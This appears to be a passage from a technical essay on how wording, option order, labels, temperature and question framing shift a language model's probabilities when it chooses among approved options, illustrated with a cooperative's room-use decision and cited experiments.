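The method of enforcing the permitted set can change the probabilities, though. Suppose a model has to name either the library or the garden room, and starts with "library" with probability 0.6 and "garden" with probability 0.4. After "garden", it writes "room" half the time and "shed" the other half. The garden room therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the library has 0.6, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the garden room 0.25. If the program instead blocks every token that would lead to an option outside the permitted set, "room" becomes certain after "garden", and the garden room gets 0.4. An auditor therefore has to calculate the probabilities using the same method as the system.

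### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. Each token of the reasoning is also a random draw, and the answer depends on what the model has written by then. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) splits the probability of a chain of reasoning into the probability of each step given the earlier ones, followed by the probability of the answer given all the steps. Adding up over every reasoning text r that the model might write gives

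P(option | context) = Σ P(r | context) × P(option | context, r).

Wording can therefore affect the model's choice through the first factor, by changing which reasoning the model is likely to write, while the second factor stays the same.

Suppose the cooperative's model starts by comparing the uses on either how many members they serve or how little they cost. If it starts with members served, it picks the library with probability 0.98, and if it starts with cost, with probability 0.02. The rewritten reason raises the probability of starting with members served from 0.34 to 0.57. The library's overall probability therefore rises from 0.34 × 0.98 + 0.66 × 0.02 ≈ 0.35 to 0.57 × 0.98 + 0.43 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57, as in the original example. But an auditor who looked only at the final answer's token would find a library probability of 0.98 or 0.02 in every run, before and after the rewriting, and might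 conclude that the choice was nearly certain and the wording had no effect.

There is some evidence that real reasoning settles early like this. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one solution of about 67,000 characters to a mathematics problem by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. At each line break, the researchers had the model finish the solution 16 times to estimate its chance of reaching the correct answer. The estimate varied between 0.62 and 1.00 in the first 26% of the text, while the model set up a calculation, got it wrong and corrected it. After that, the estimate stayed at 1.00. Much of the later text still contained uncertain tokens, but the uncertainty was between interchangeable wordings.

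*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model compares two accounting figures and is highly certain of all but three pivotal tokens. These determine what the first figure refers to, whether the second belongs to 2023 or 2024, and whether the figures agree. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses the term *commitment point* for the position where a model's uncertainty is most informative about whether it will fail, and treats later uncertainty as noise. All three works concern problems with right answers, and two of these findings come from single illustrative traces, so they don't establish where a model commits to an answer when several are acceptable.

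Researchers can measure a model's leaning before it finishes reasoning. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) interrupts the reasoning, adds a fixed phrase that introduces an answer, and records the probabilities of the tokens that follow. But this gives the leaning for only one reasoning text, while the sampling distribution averages over all the reasoning texts the model could produce. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all their models because they couldn't extract the token probabilities after deliberation. For a system that reasons first, the practical way to estimate the distribution is to run the whole process many times and count the answers.

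### The same push at different starting points

For a choice between two options, suppose a stakeholder's favourite starts with probability p, and her wording adds d to its log-odds at T = 1. This multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by eᵈ, so the new probability is

p′ = p eᵈ / (1 − p + p eᵈ).

With d = 2, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4. How much probability that moves depends heavily on the starting point:

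| Probability before | Probability after, d = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The largest gain comes from a start somewhat below one half. To see why, write the probability as a function of the log-odds x, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is an S-shaped curve with slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is greatest at x = 0 and falls away equally on both sides. The wording moves the model along a stretch of the curve of length d, and the climb is greatest when the middle of that stretch is at zero. The log-odds then go from −d/2 to d/2, and the gain is

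σ(d/2) − σ(−d/2) = (e^(d/2) − 1) / (e^(d/2) + 1) = tanh(d/4).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The maximum gain is about 0.24 for d = 1, when the probability goes from 0.38 to 0.62, and about 0.46 for d = 2. For small d the maximum is close to d/4, so adding 0.1 to the log-odds can raise the probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

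A large enough d can still give an unlikely option an even chance. Starting from a probability of 0.01, this requires d = ln 99, or about 4.6. A smaller rise, from 0.01 to 0.07, can also matter when a system makes the same kind of choice many times. A model that used to call a tool in 1 conversation out of 100 would now call it in 7.

### A ceiling for any number of options

With more than two options, a text may raise some scores and lower others by different amounts. Let cᵢ be the change in option i's score at T = 1, and let D be the largest cᵢ minus the smallest. The probability shift is at most tanh(D/4), however many options there are.

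The proof reduces the problem to two options:

1. Let A be the group of options whose probability rises. The probability shift equals the total gain of A, because every other option loses probability or stays the same.
2. The new wording multiplies the weight of option i by exp(cᵢ). The total weight of A therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(max c), and the total weight of the rest by a factor of at least exp(min c).
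3. The odds of A against the rest therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(max c − min c) = exp(D), so A's log-odds rise by at most D.
4. By the two-option result, A gains at most tanh(D/4).

Cohen and Fausti (2023) prove a more general form of the result in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, and their proof also divides the outcomes into two groups. They call D the *Hilbert metric*, a measure of distance between two distributions. The right-hand side of their theorem is 2 tanh(D/4) because they define total variation without the factor of one half.

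An auditor can calculate D without access to the model's scores. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of option i before and after the change of wording, D is the largest value of ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) across the options minus the smallest.

In the cooperative, multiplying the library's odds by e^0.9 raises them from 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.538 to 1.324, a probability of 0.570. The shift is 0.220, and the ceiling is tanh(0.9/4) = 0.221. (The rounded probabilities in the cooperative's table give a D of 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.226.) Cohen and Fausti show that two distributions can reach the ceiling exactly. With D = 0.9, this happens when the favoured group starts at 1/(1 + e^0.45) ≈ 0.39. The library's shift came close to the ceiling because it started nearby, at 0.35. If it had started at 0.05, the same rewriting would have raised the probability by only 0.06.

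The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so criticizing rival options works as well as praising one's own. The member could have added 0.9 to the library's score, or added 0.5 and subtracted 0.4 from each of the other two, and the probabilities would be the same. An auditor who checks only what a stakeholder writes about its own option can miss much of that stakeholder's influence.

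The ceiling also suggests a safeguard. A system that guaranteed a small D for any change to a single report would limit how much probability that report could move. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) calls procedures with this kind of guarantee *range-bounded*.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the effect

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but wording can still affect the choice because the scores depend on the context. The softmax can't divide by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*. A low temperature above zero magnifies the differences between scores, because the softmax divides every score by T. A change of d in a score then counts as d/T, and the ceiling becomes tanh(D/(4T)).

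If the cooperative's model picks a one-token label, the rewritten reason adds 0.9 to the library's score at each temperature.

| Temperature | Library before | Library after | Probability shift | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (the limit) |

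At temperature zero, the model always chooses the option with the highest score. The workshop's score is originally ahead of the library's by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.134. A rewording that adds 0.13 to the library's score therefore leaves the choice unchanged, while one that adds 0.14 makes the model choose the library every time. At T = 1, adding 0.14 raises the library's chance only from 0.35 to 0.38.

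Greedy decoding blocks some influence. The garden room's score is 0.47 below the workshop's, so a text that adds 0.40 to it has no effect at temperature zero, whereas at T = 1 it would raise the garden room's chance from 0.25 to 0.33. If one option's lead is larger than any change stakeholders can make to the scores, they can't change the choice under greedy decoding. But near a tie, whoever makes the last small improvement determines the choice, and a stakeholder who can test drafts on the same model can find out when her option has taken the lead.

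Greedy decoding also makes the influence harder to measure. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the influence of a piece of context as the change in an output's log probability when they remove that piece. They note that this works for sampling but not for greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding every output has a probability of 0 or 1, so the change is zero until the output flips and infinite when it does. To see how close the decision was, an auditor needs the underlying scores as well as the final picks.

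When a model reasons before it chooses, or writes out long option names, the temperature acts on every token, so the figures in the table don't apply exactly. Even at temperature zero, near-ties can occur anywhere in the model's reasoning. If two openings have almost equal scores, a small change in a member's text can switch which one the model writes, and the rest of the reasoning may then lead to a different use. This can happen even when the final options don't look close.

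### Which approved options are easiest to steer

Wording shifts the most probability between options the model scores about equally. An approval process can make such near-ties common if it removes the weak options and leaves several good ones. But an auditor can't infer a near-tie from the approvals alone, because it depends on the model's scores. The workshop and the library both have five approvals, but if the model gave the workshop a probability of 0.99 and the library 0.01, adding 2 to the library's score would raise its probability to only about 0.07 at T = 1.

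If a model is choosing among 20 equally likely options, adding 2 to one option's score raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.28. This is a smaller gain than the same addition would produce with two equally likely options. At temperature zero, however, the model always chooses the highest-scoring option, so even the smallest advantage over the other 19 is enough.

If wording works this way, flip rates should be highest on questions where the model is least certain. A test on questions with one clearly best option will therefore tend to understate the effect of wording in a system whose approved options are close.

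A choice between options the model rates equally can still matter to the stakeholders. Two products may suit a buyer equally well, but only one seller gets the sale. Each seller therefore has a strong reason to work on its product's description, and the buyer may never notice a difference in quality to complain about.

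## Decide which influences on the choice should count

A seller might add a laptop's battery life to its description, or just the word "unrivalled". Only the battery life gives a buyer's agent information to choose by, but both edits may change the probability that the agent picks the laptop by the same amount. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of the change which edit's influence is a fault. The designer has to settle that beforehand by stating what may influence the choice.

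The model's choice could be unaffected by the stakeholders' reports, reflect how many people favour each option, or adapt to the person or situation it serves. There are good arguments for all three.

### Ignoring the reports

The argument for ignoring the reports is that they already counted at the approval stage. The cooperative's members agreed to a rule that counts every approval once. If the model then reads their reasons, a persuasive member influences the choice a second time, by an amount nobody agreed to. Members who sort the uses into welcome and unwelcome also keep their incentive to approve honestly if the model ignores the reasons and draws fairly.

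However, a language model that sees only the names of the options does not choose among them with equal probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random coin flip answered heads 85% of the time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. Without the reasons, the cooperative's pick would depend on associations like these, so a designer who takes this position has little use for a model in the second stage. The position also cannot work for apps, because the model learns what an app does from its developer's description.

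### Reflecting how many people favour each option

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define several ways for an AI system to serve people who disagree. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer with the same probability as people in a reference population. They recommend it mainly for simulating a population, for instance to pilot a survey. The best argument for using it to choose among approved options is fairness over time. If a group makes many such choices and the model always picks the most popular option, people who are consistently in the minority never get their way, whereas choosing in proportion to support gives them a share of the decisions.

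Sorensen and colleagues worry that a proportional model will sometimes give a harmful answer because some people hold it, and they suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. A permitted set already does this. For example, the gym has no chance of winning even though it has two approvals.

Probabilities in proportion to the 14 approvals for the permitted uses would be about 0.36 each for the workshop and the library and 0.29 for the garden room. The model's original probabilities were close to these, with a probability shift of 0.04. After the member rewrote her reason, the shift was 0.21. Nobody's approvals had changed, so by the proportional standard her rewriting made the pick worse, even if everything she wrote was true.

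The designer still has to decide what to count. Approvals don't show which use each member likes best, so shares of approvals can differ from shares of favourites. Shares of approvals also depend on how the list divides the options. If the list had split the library into two options, one with desks and one with armchairs, and the same five members had approved both, the library's combined share would have risen from 5/14 (0.36) to 10/19 (0.53).

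Choosing the population can be even harder. The seven members of a cooperative are easy to list, but *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a general system could take its shares from global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups. It adds that opinions change and that existing ones may reflect structural inequality.

By default, current models don't choose answers in proportion to how many people favor them. Sorensen and colleagues gave survey questions to models before and after developers tuned them as assistants, and almost all the tuned versions matched human answers less closely than the untuned ones. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means identical. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have tried to align a model's output distribution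 with a distribution of human values. A designer who wants exact shares can have an ordinary program run a lottery weighted by the votes.

### Adapting to the person or situation served

Sorensen and colleagues also propose *steerable pluralism*, in which the model receives an attribute along with the question, such as a value, a perspective or a group, and must faithfully reflect that attribute in its response. The best argument for this is that approval only shows that an option is acceptable in general. Two calendar tools may both have passed review, but a user about to board a plane needs the one that works offline.

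As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to decide which attributes may steer the model. Somebody also has to decide who may set them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with user sovereignty. The user can say that she is travelling, but a developer who writes "always the right choice for travellers" is trying to set that attribute for her through the same context window. The model's adaptation may look the same in both cases. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that research on steerability overlaps with research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Whether the influence is legitimate depends on who had the authority to steer the model, which can't be determined from the output.

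Even authorised steering can miss its target. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that a change in the model's answers is no evidence of faithfulness. For a group g they compute

Δ = D(P₀, P_g) − D(P_s, P_g),

where P₀ is the model's distribution without steering, P_s its distribution with steering, P_g the group's real distribution of answers and D a measure of distance. Only a positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. The improvement should also survive a paraphrase of the instruction, and questions on which the groups barely differ should stay roughly where they were.

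Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, steered four models towards the answers of 13 American demographic groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unsteered models matched the target group's answer 29% of the time. A one-line description of the group raised this only to 30%, and the better of two training methods raised it to 41%. That method improved the match for every group but widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups. For example, the models already matched Democrats more often than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the difference.

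Steering naturally suits an agent that acts for one user. It suits the cooperative less well, because seven people who want different things share the room. The members could still agree on an attribute in advance, such as priority for people with limited mobility, and put it in the model's instructions.

### Whether written reasons should count

One argument for letting the model read reasons is that approvals don't show how strongly people care. Suppose the library's five supporters would each visit it once a month, while the garden room's four supporters would each use theirs daily. The library wins by five approvals to four, even though the garden room would get about 120 visits a month to the library's 5. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Borda rule, which rewards broad acceptability over strong support and can favour bland options over ones that some people love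 and others oppose.

Reasons can also contain facts that were not inputs to the rule. For example, a ballot has no space to report that part of the room is damp. Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from diverse people makes a group less likely to miss something important. They think open-ended comments are informative and natural to give, but doubt that current methods can use them well to align a system.

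The main argument against this is that influence would then go to people who write well or have access to a model that does. Some experiments support that argument. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a note in the prompt argued for a wrong answer. Assertive wording raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points compared with hedged wording, and by 27 when the note included a rationale. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes an example in which three agents gave a deciding model the correct answer, but the model followed two others whose emotional rationales it called more "compelling".

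However, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found no benefit from rhetoric. Across eight models, simply repeating an answer led the model to adopt it 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. These results would be compatible if sounding certain matters more than eloquence, although the experiments are too different to confirm it. If so, people who hedge honestly would lose influence, and a member could gain influence by removing words like "perhaps".

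The case for counting facts is stronger than the case for counting declarations of feeling. Other people can check whether the room is damp, but any member can easily write that she cares more than her neighbours do. A designer who wants to count strength of feeling should ask everyone to report it in the same form, such as expected visits per month, and accept that some will exaggerate. The cooperative could also circulate the reasons before the vote, so that members can consider the facts when they approve options. Ignoring the reasons afterwards would then be easier to defend.

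### Two requirements a designer can test

The requirements here suit a designer who wants facts to count and wording not to. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, draw this distinction for people who read a model's advice. They compare the result a reader would get by using the information rationally with the result the reader actually gets from that wording, and count the shortfall as the cost of the wording. With a model as the reader, the same idea gives two requirements:

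- **Invariance.** If two contexts differ only in ways that keep the relevant meaning, such as the order of the options, the length or tone of a reason, or unsupported praise, every permitted option must have the same probability in both.
- **Responsiveness.** If a context gains a new relevant fact, the probabilities must move in a direction that the designer stated beforehand.

Invariance tests and directional expectation tests both come from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced them for language software in *Beyond Accuracy*. They found that changing a place name in a tweet altered the verdict of Google's sentiment classifier in 20.8% of cases, and that adding a rude sentence made its verdict noticeably more positive in 34.6%. Such tests compare two outputs, so they don't require a known right answer and are suitable for a permitted set, where every option is acceptable.

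A system has to meet both requirements, because a model that always picked the use that comes first alphabetically would satisfy invariance perfectly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models that act as judges of text. With thresholds set for high invariance, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but responded to only 31.9% of those that should have. Invariance isn't guaranteed either, since *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a request made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks across 25 such judges.

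Applied to the cooperative, the requirements give a clear verdict on each of three ways the member might rewrite her reason for the library.

| Rewrite | Requirement | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the same points at three times the length | Invariance | No change |
| She adds that the library is clearly the best option | Invariance | No change |
| She adds that a builder found damp where the workshop's machines would have to stand | Responsiveness | The workshop loses ground to both other uses |

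The assertion adds some information, because her ballot didn't show which of her approved uses she liked best. A designer who wants favourites to count should ask everyone for them on the ballot, so that praise in the text adds no information.

The damp should lower the workshop's probability, but it gives no reason to prefer the library to the garden room. Those two started at 0.35 and 0.25, so their ratio should stay at 7 to 5. If the workshop fell to 0.25, the library should rise to about 0.44 and the garden room to about 0.31. In the cooperative's original example, the library rose to 0.57 while the garden room fell to 0.17. If the damp was the only new fact in her text, something else in the wording must have influenced the choice.

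The designer should work out which way the fact should shift the choice from the fact itself, regardless of what the member claims it implies. If the whole room were damp, the model should also become less likely to choose the library over the garden room, because damp spoils books, even if the member's text mentioned only rusting tools.

Deciding which changes keep the meaning also takes care. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" as an equivalent rewrite, but treats replacing it with "should avoid" as a change in strength that should be allowed to affect a verdict. Similarly, changing "the builder found damp" to "the builder may have found damp" softens the tone and weakens the evidence.

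### A true fact, selectively chosen

Suppose the builder also offered to fix the damp for less than the price of the library's shelves, and the member knows this but leaves it out. Her text is true and relevant, so responsiveness requires the system to favor the workshop less. Yet a reader who knew about the offer would hardly mark the workshop down. Her omission can therefore mislead a system that passes both tests.

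Banning selective reasons wouldn't work, because every short text leaves something out. Relying on the workshop's supporters to reply is more promising, but they have to see her text before the model picks, and one of them has to know about the builder's offer. It would be better for members to submit facts to a list that everyone can correct or add to, and for the model to read that list without names or conclusions. Whoever edits the list gains some influence, so members need to be able to see what the editor removed.

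App developers are unlikely to correct one another's descriptions. A platform could instead require every developer to fill in the same fields, including the price and what the app can't do, so any omission shows up as a blank.

An auditor can run the model twice, once with the member's text and once with all the known facts in neutral words. The shift in probability between the two runs estimates the combined effect of which facts she included and how she phrased them. The comparison can't reveal facts she left out if the auditor doesn't know them either.

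### Whether every stakeholder should have equal influence

To treat written reasons the way an anonymous voting rule treats votes, a model must not change its probabilities when the names on two texts are swapped. The model in *Position Matters More Than Channel* failed a test of this kind. Its error rate rose by about 10 points when the same note was attributed to the session organiser or a professor instead of another participant, or by 25 points when a rationale was given.

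Anonymity means that the same text has the same effect whoever submits it. Requiring every stakeholder's text to affect the choice equally would be a stricter standard, and would conflict with responsiveness, because the member who reports the damp should have more effect than a neighbour who writes only that she likes books.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss reasons to depart even from anonymity. Some evaluators are more experienced, and some have influenced one another, so their input isn't independent. The second reason matters a lot for free text. A repeated fact should count only once, so if three members paste in the same paragraph about the damp, the model should respond as if it had read the paragraph once. But if the designer wants the pick to reflect how many people favour each use, the model should still count each of those members' preferences.

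Even with equal weights, influence depends on what the designer counts as a unit. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every perspective gets the same weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. A developer that lists the same tool under two names could gain influence in the same way. Voting theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can benefit from taking part under several identities, and a platform with open registration needs similar protection.

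Equal influence makes most sense when the stakeholders are the people the decision is for, as in the cooperative. Sellers and app developers have no comparable claim to an equal share of the picks. They can fairly expect the same rules and the same treatment of the same facts, but the model should choose what serves the user, so a seller whose product suits her better should be chosen more often.

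## How much order, labels and framing move the choice

Whoever writes the model's prompt has to order the options, label them and word the question. These decisions can change the model's probability of choosing each option, even if the stakeholders' reports stay the same. That person may have no interest in the result and may not realise that these decisions affect it.

| Part of the context | Who usually controls it | Example |
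|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Whoever compiles the list, or the software that sorts it | A registry lists tools by date of registration |
| Labels | Whoever builds the prompt template | The options appear as A, B and C |
| Names | The stakeholder who puts the option forward | A developer names its app |
| The rest of the list | The rule or review that approves options | A platform approves many similar tools |
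| The question | The operator, or the user | "Which do you prefer?" |
| Background | The user, or the site where an agent is working | An agent shops on a page sorted by price |
| Source names | The platform, or a stakeholder describing itself | A story carries a news agency's name |

A sorting rule can shift control over the order from one party to another. If a platform sorts its apps alphabetically, a developer can move up the list by choosing a name that starts with A. Similarly, whoever proposes a use first gets the top spot if the cooperative lists the uses in the order members proposed them.

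Many experiments on these effects use questions with one correct answer. If a model changes its answer when the options are shuffled, at least one of its answers was wrong, and a model that can find the correct answer may keep choosing it in any order. Every option in a permitted set is acceptable, so there is no correct answer to keep the choice stable. Experiments without a correct answer are therefore a better guide to the cooperative's situation, but they are less common.

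### The order of the options

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured how the order of options affects *System One models*, which return a probability for each listed answer in a single pass, without writing any text. Agents use such models for fast decisions, such as which tool should handle a request. The researchers built one from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by listing the options under letters and reading off the letters' probabilities. They asked each question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled, and counted how often the answer changed.

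In one task, the model had to identify what a bank customer wanted, and in the other it had to match a message to a newsgroup. Both have correct answers. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the flip rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0% on the banking task and from 5.3% to 18.7% on the newsgroup task. A second open model, Gemma 4 12B, flipped less often. The averages over both models and both tasks rise steadily:

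| Number of options | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 79.3% |
| 16 | 14.0% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 73.0% |

Order also matters more when the questions are harder. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions with ten options, shuffling the options changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five datasets, ranging from 5.9% on the banking task to 27.7% on MMLU-Pro. It gives the same answer when an identical request is repeated, so these changes come from the order, not from random sampling. Five open models trained specifically for such decisions still changed between 12.3% and 30.6% of their answers.

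To measure Qwen3-8B's certainty independently of option order, Huang and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about each option alone and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With 20 options, the flip rate was 7% when the leading option's probability was at least 0.999, about 17% between 0.9 and 0.999, 30% between 0.8 and 0.9, and over a third below 0.8. Longer lists also made the model uncertain more often, with its leading option falling below 0.9 on 7% of questions with two options and 24% with 20.

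The model's confidence in its answer to the full list did little to reveal any of this. Across the same groups of questions, the average probability of that answer ranged only from 93% to 99.5%. So the options looked close when the model scored them separately, but not in the prompt that produced the answer. If an option has a probability of 0.93 in one order and loses to another option after a shuffle, its probability must have dropped to 0.5 or less, and its log-odds by at least 2.6. An auditor who checks the probabilities in only one order can mistake a choice that depends on the order for a firm one.

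In over 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three options that the model scored highest when it rated each option separately. For Qwen3-8B, both answers were among those three in 43% of flips on the banking task and 80% on the newsgroup task.

Moving options that a model has almost no chance of choosing can also change which of the others it chooses. Huang and colleagues kept each question's top three options in place, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 14.0% when they shuffled only the top three and 17.8% when they shuffled all the options. An auditor who holds only the main contenders in place has therefore not controlled for order.

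A flip rate doesn't show which positions models choose more often, but *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tests this for long lists. The researchers gave open models from four families between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of them correct, in tasks such as medical diagnosis. The models tended to choose options near the start of the list, and this bias grew as the list got longer. It persisted when the researchers reversed the option numbers, which suggests that an option's position mattered and not just its number.

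In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and 80 options, Lin and colleagues first identified the wrong option the model was most likely to choose, then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later the correct answer appeared, the less often the model chose it over that wrong option. Prompt length only partly explains why the model does worse with long lists. When they padded the prompt with irrelevant text, accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on average on one task and fell by 6.5 on another, but it did not decline steadily as it did when they added options. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did little to reduce the bias towards early options.

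The order of options is a bigger concern for a platform with 160 approved tools than for a cooperative with three permitted uses, but it can affect short lists too. Huang and colleagues report that the makers of Jev, a commercial System One model, warn in its documentation that it tends to favour the first option. The makers suggest rearranging the list and asking again to see whether the answer changes.

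### Position when neither option is better

Choices within a permitted set have no right answer, like the choice of which of two names is nicer. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between pairs of common first names, pairs of numbers and pairs of fictional cities. For each kind of item, they showed 200 pairs in both orders with 50 versions of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model.

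Every pair appeared in both orders, so if the item listed first wins a share f of the comparisons, an item wins with an average probability of f when it comes first and 1 − f when it comes second. Moving an item from second place to first therefore raises its average chance of winning by 2f − 1.

| Model | First name wins | Gain from going first | First number wins | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
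| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 64 points | 63% | 26 points |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 14 points | 57% | 14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 4 points | 59% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 2 points | 50% | 0 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 2 points | 48% | −4 points |

The effect on names was too small to distinguish from chance for two of the models, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 64 points. In an evenly matched pair, that corresponds to a change of about 3.0 in log-odds, which few written arguments would be likely to overcome. If the cooperative's model behaved this way, the person who typed the list would have more influence over its choice than any member.

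The direction of the position effect can also change with the subject. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position effect when comparing names, but when it compared cities it chose the first one only 39% of the time, so listing a city first lowered its chance of being chosen by 22 percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with no position effect in one task will have none in another, or that being listed first always helps. Blumer and colleagues also mostly tested smaller, cheaper models, so the figures may not apply to their developers' flagship models.

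### Labels and names

Shuffling options usually changes their labels as well as their positions. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that traces order effects largely to models' preferences for particular labels, such as certain letters. Their own shuffle of the 17 weaker options shows that labels can't be the whole explanation, because the leading options kept their letters. Numbers may not be neutral labels either, since one model answered 7 in 97% of its "random" picks. The person who builds the template usually sets the labels once for all the system's decisions, so a model's preference for a label can favour the same position thousands of times.

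In the comparisons by Blumer and colleagues, four of the five models chose a stakeholder whose first name starts with a vowel over one whose name doesn't about 75% of the time. Names that were more popular for babies born in 2020 won between 65% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. Among fictional cities, the longer name won less than 43% of the time.

With only 200 names, a model that ranked them for some unrelated reason would still appear to favour certain features by chance, so the researchers generated random rankings for comparison. Names with softer "bouba" sounds won between 53% and 62% of the time, but they also won 58% of the time under one of the random rankings, so this result is much less secure than the one for vowels.

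When the options are first names, the model has only the name to go on. An app also has a description and a purpose, so its name probably affects the choice less. But Huang and colleagues cite a finding that System One models can follow an option's name instead of its definition when the two conflict. A developer could exploit this by giving a narrow tool a broad name while keeping its description accurate.

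### The wording of the question

Blumer and colleagues used 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", replacing "names" with "numbers" or "cities" where needed. A person would treat most of them as the same question. The wording accounted for 1.3% to 19.5% of the variation in results, depending on the model and kind of item. Most of the rest was random variation between runs. The effect of wording wasn't statistically significant for Gemini 3 Flash's choices of names and numbers.

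When one paraphrase asked which item the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name or city that comes first alphabetically. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but if the cooperative worded its question that way, the model might choose the garden room because of alphabetical order, without considering anybody's reasons. Other differences are harder to explain. For instance, questions phrased as commands tended to favour the first option.

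The wording of the question also affected how consistent the model's choices were. In a separate set of comparisons, the researchers ranked the items to agree with as many of the model's choices as possible, then counted the choices that still contradicted the ranking. For numbers, 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the model was asked which one it would put first, compared with a third when it was asked which one it would "personally fancy". So the operator's wording can make a model choose almost as if it followed a fixed ranking, or make its choices much less predictable.

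The largest framing effect comes from a voting task. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on two descriptions of the same dilemma, running each model 20 times per description. Everyone alive must choose A or B. In the first description, those who choose A will survive, and those who choose B will die if less than 50% choose B. In the second, if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive.

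The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first description and 68.8% with the second. The size of the change varied greatly between families:

| Family | Chose B, first description | Chose B, second description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

Only DeepSeek's change was too small to be statistically significant. The percentages include runs in which a model gave no usable answer (6% of runs with the first description and 10% with the second).

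Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent, but they are equivalent only if the reader fills some gaps. The second leaves out what happens if exactly half choose each option, and it only implies that people who choose A are always safe, which the first states outright. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore come from the model having to infer what the first description makes explicit. The options aren't interchangeable either. A is always safe for the person choosing, while the case for B rests on concern for those who might choose it. The experiment shows how much the choice depends on which consequence the operator puts first, but the effect might be smaller for a choice between two equally good library plans.

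Reasoning may reduce the shift toward B. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in responses with a visible reasoning trace, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in responses without one. This was an exploratory comparison of different groups of responses, not a controlled test of the same models with reasoning on and off.

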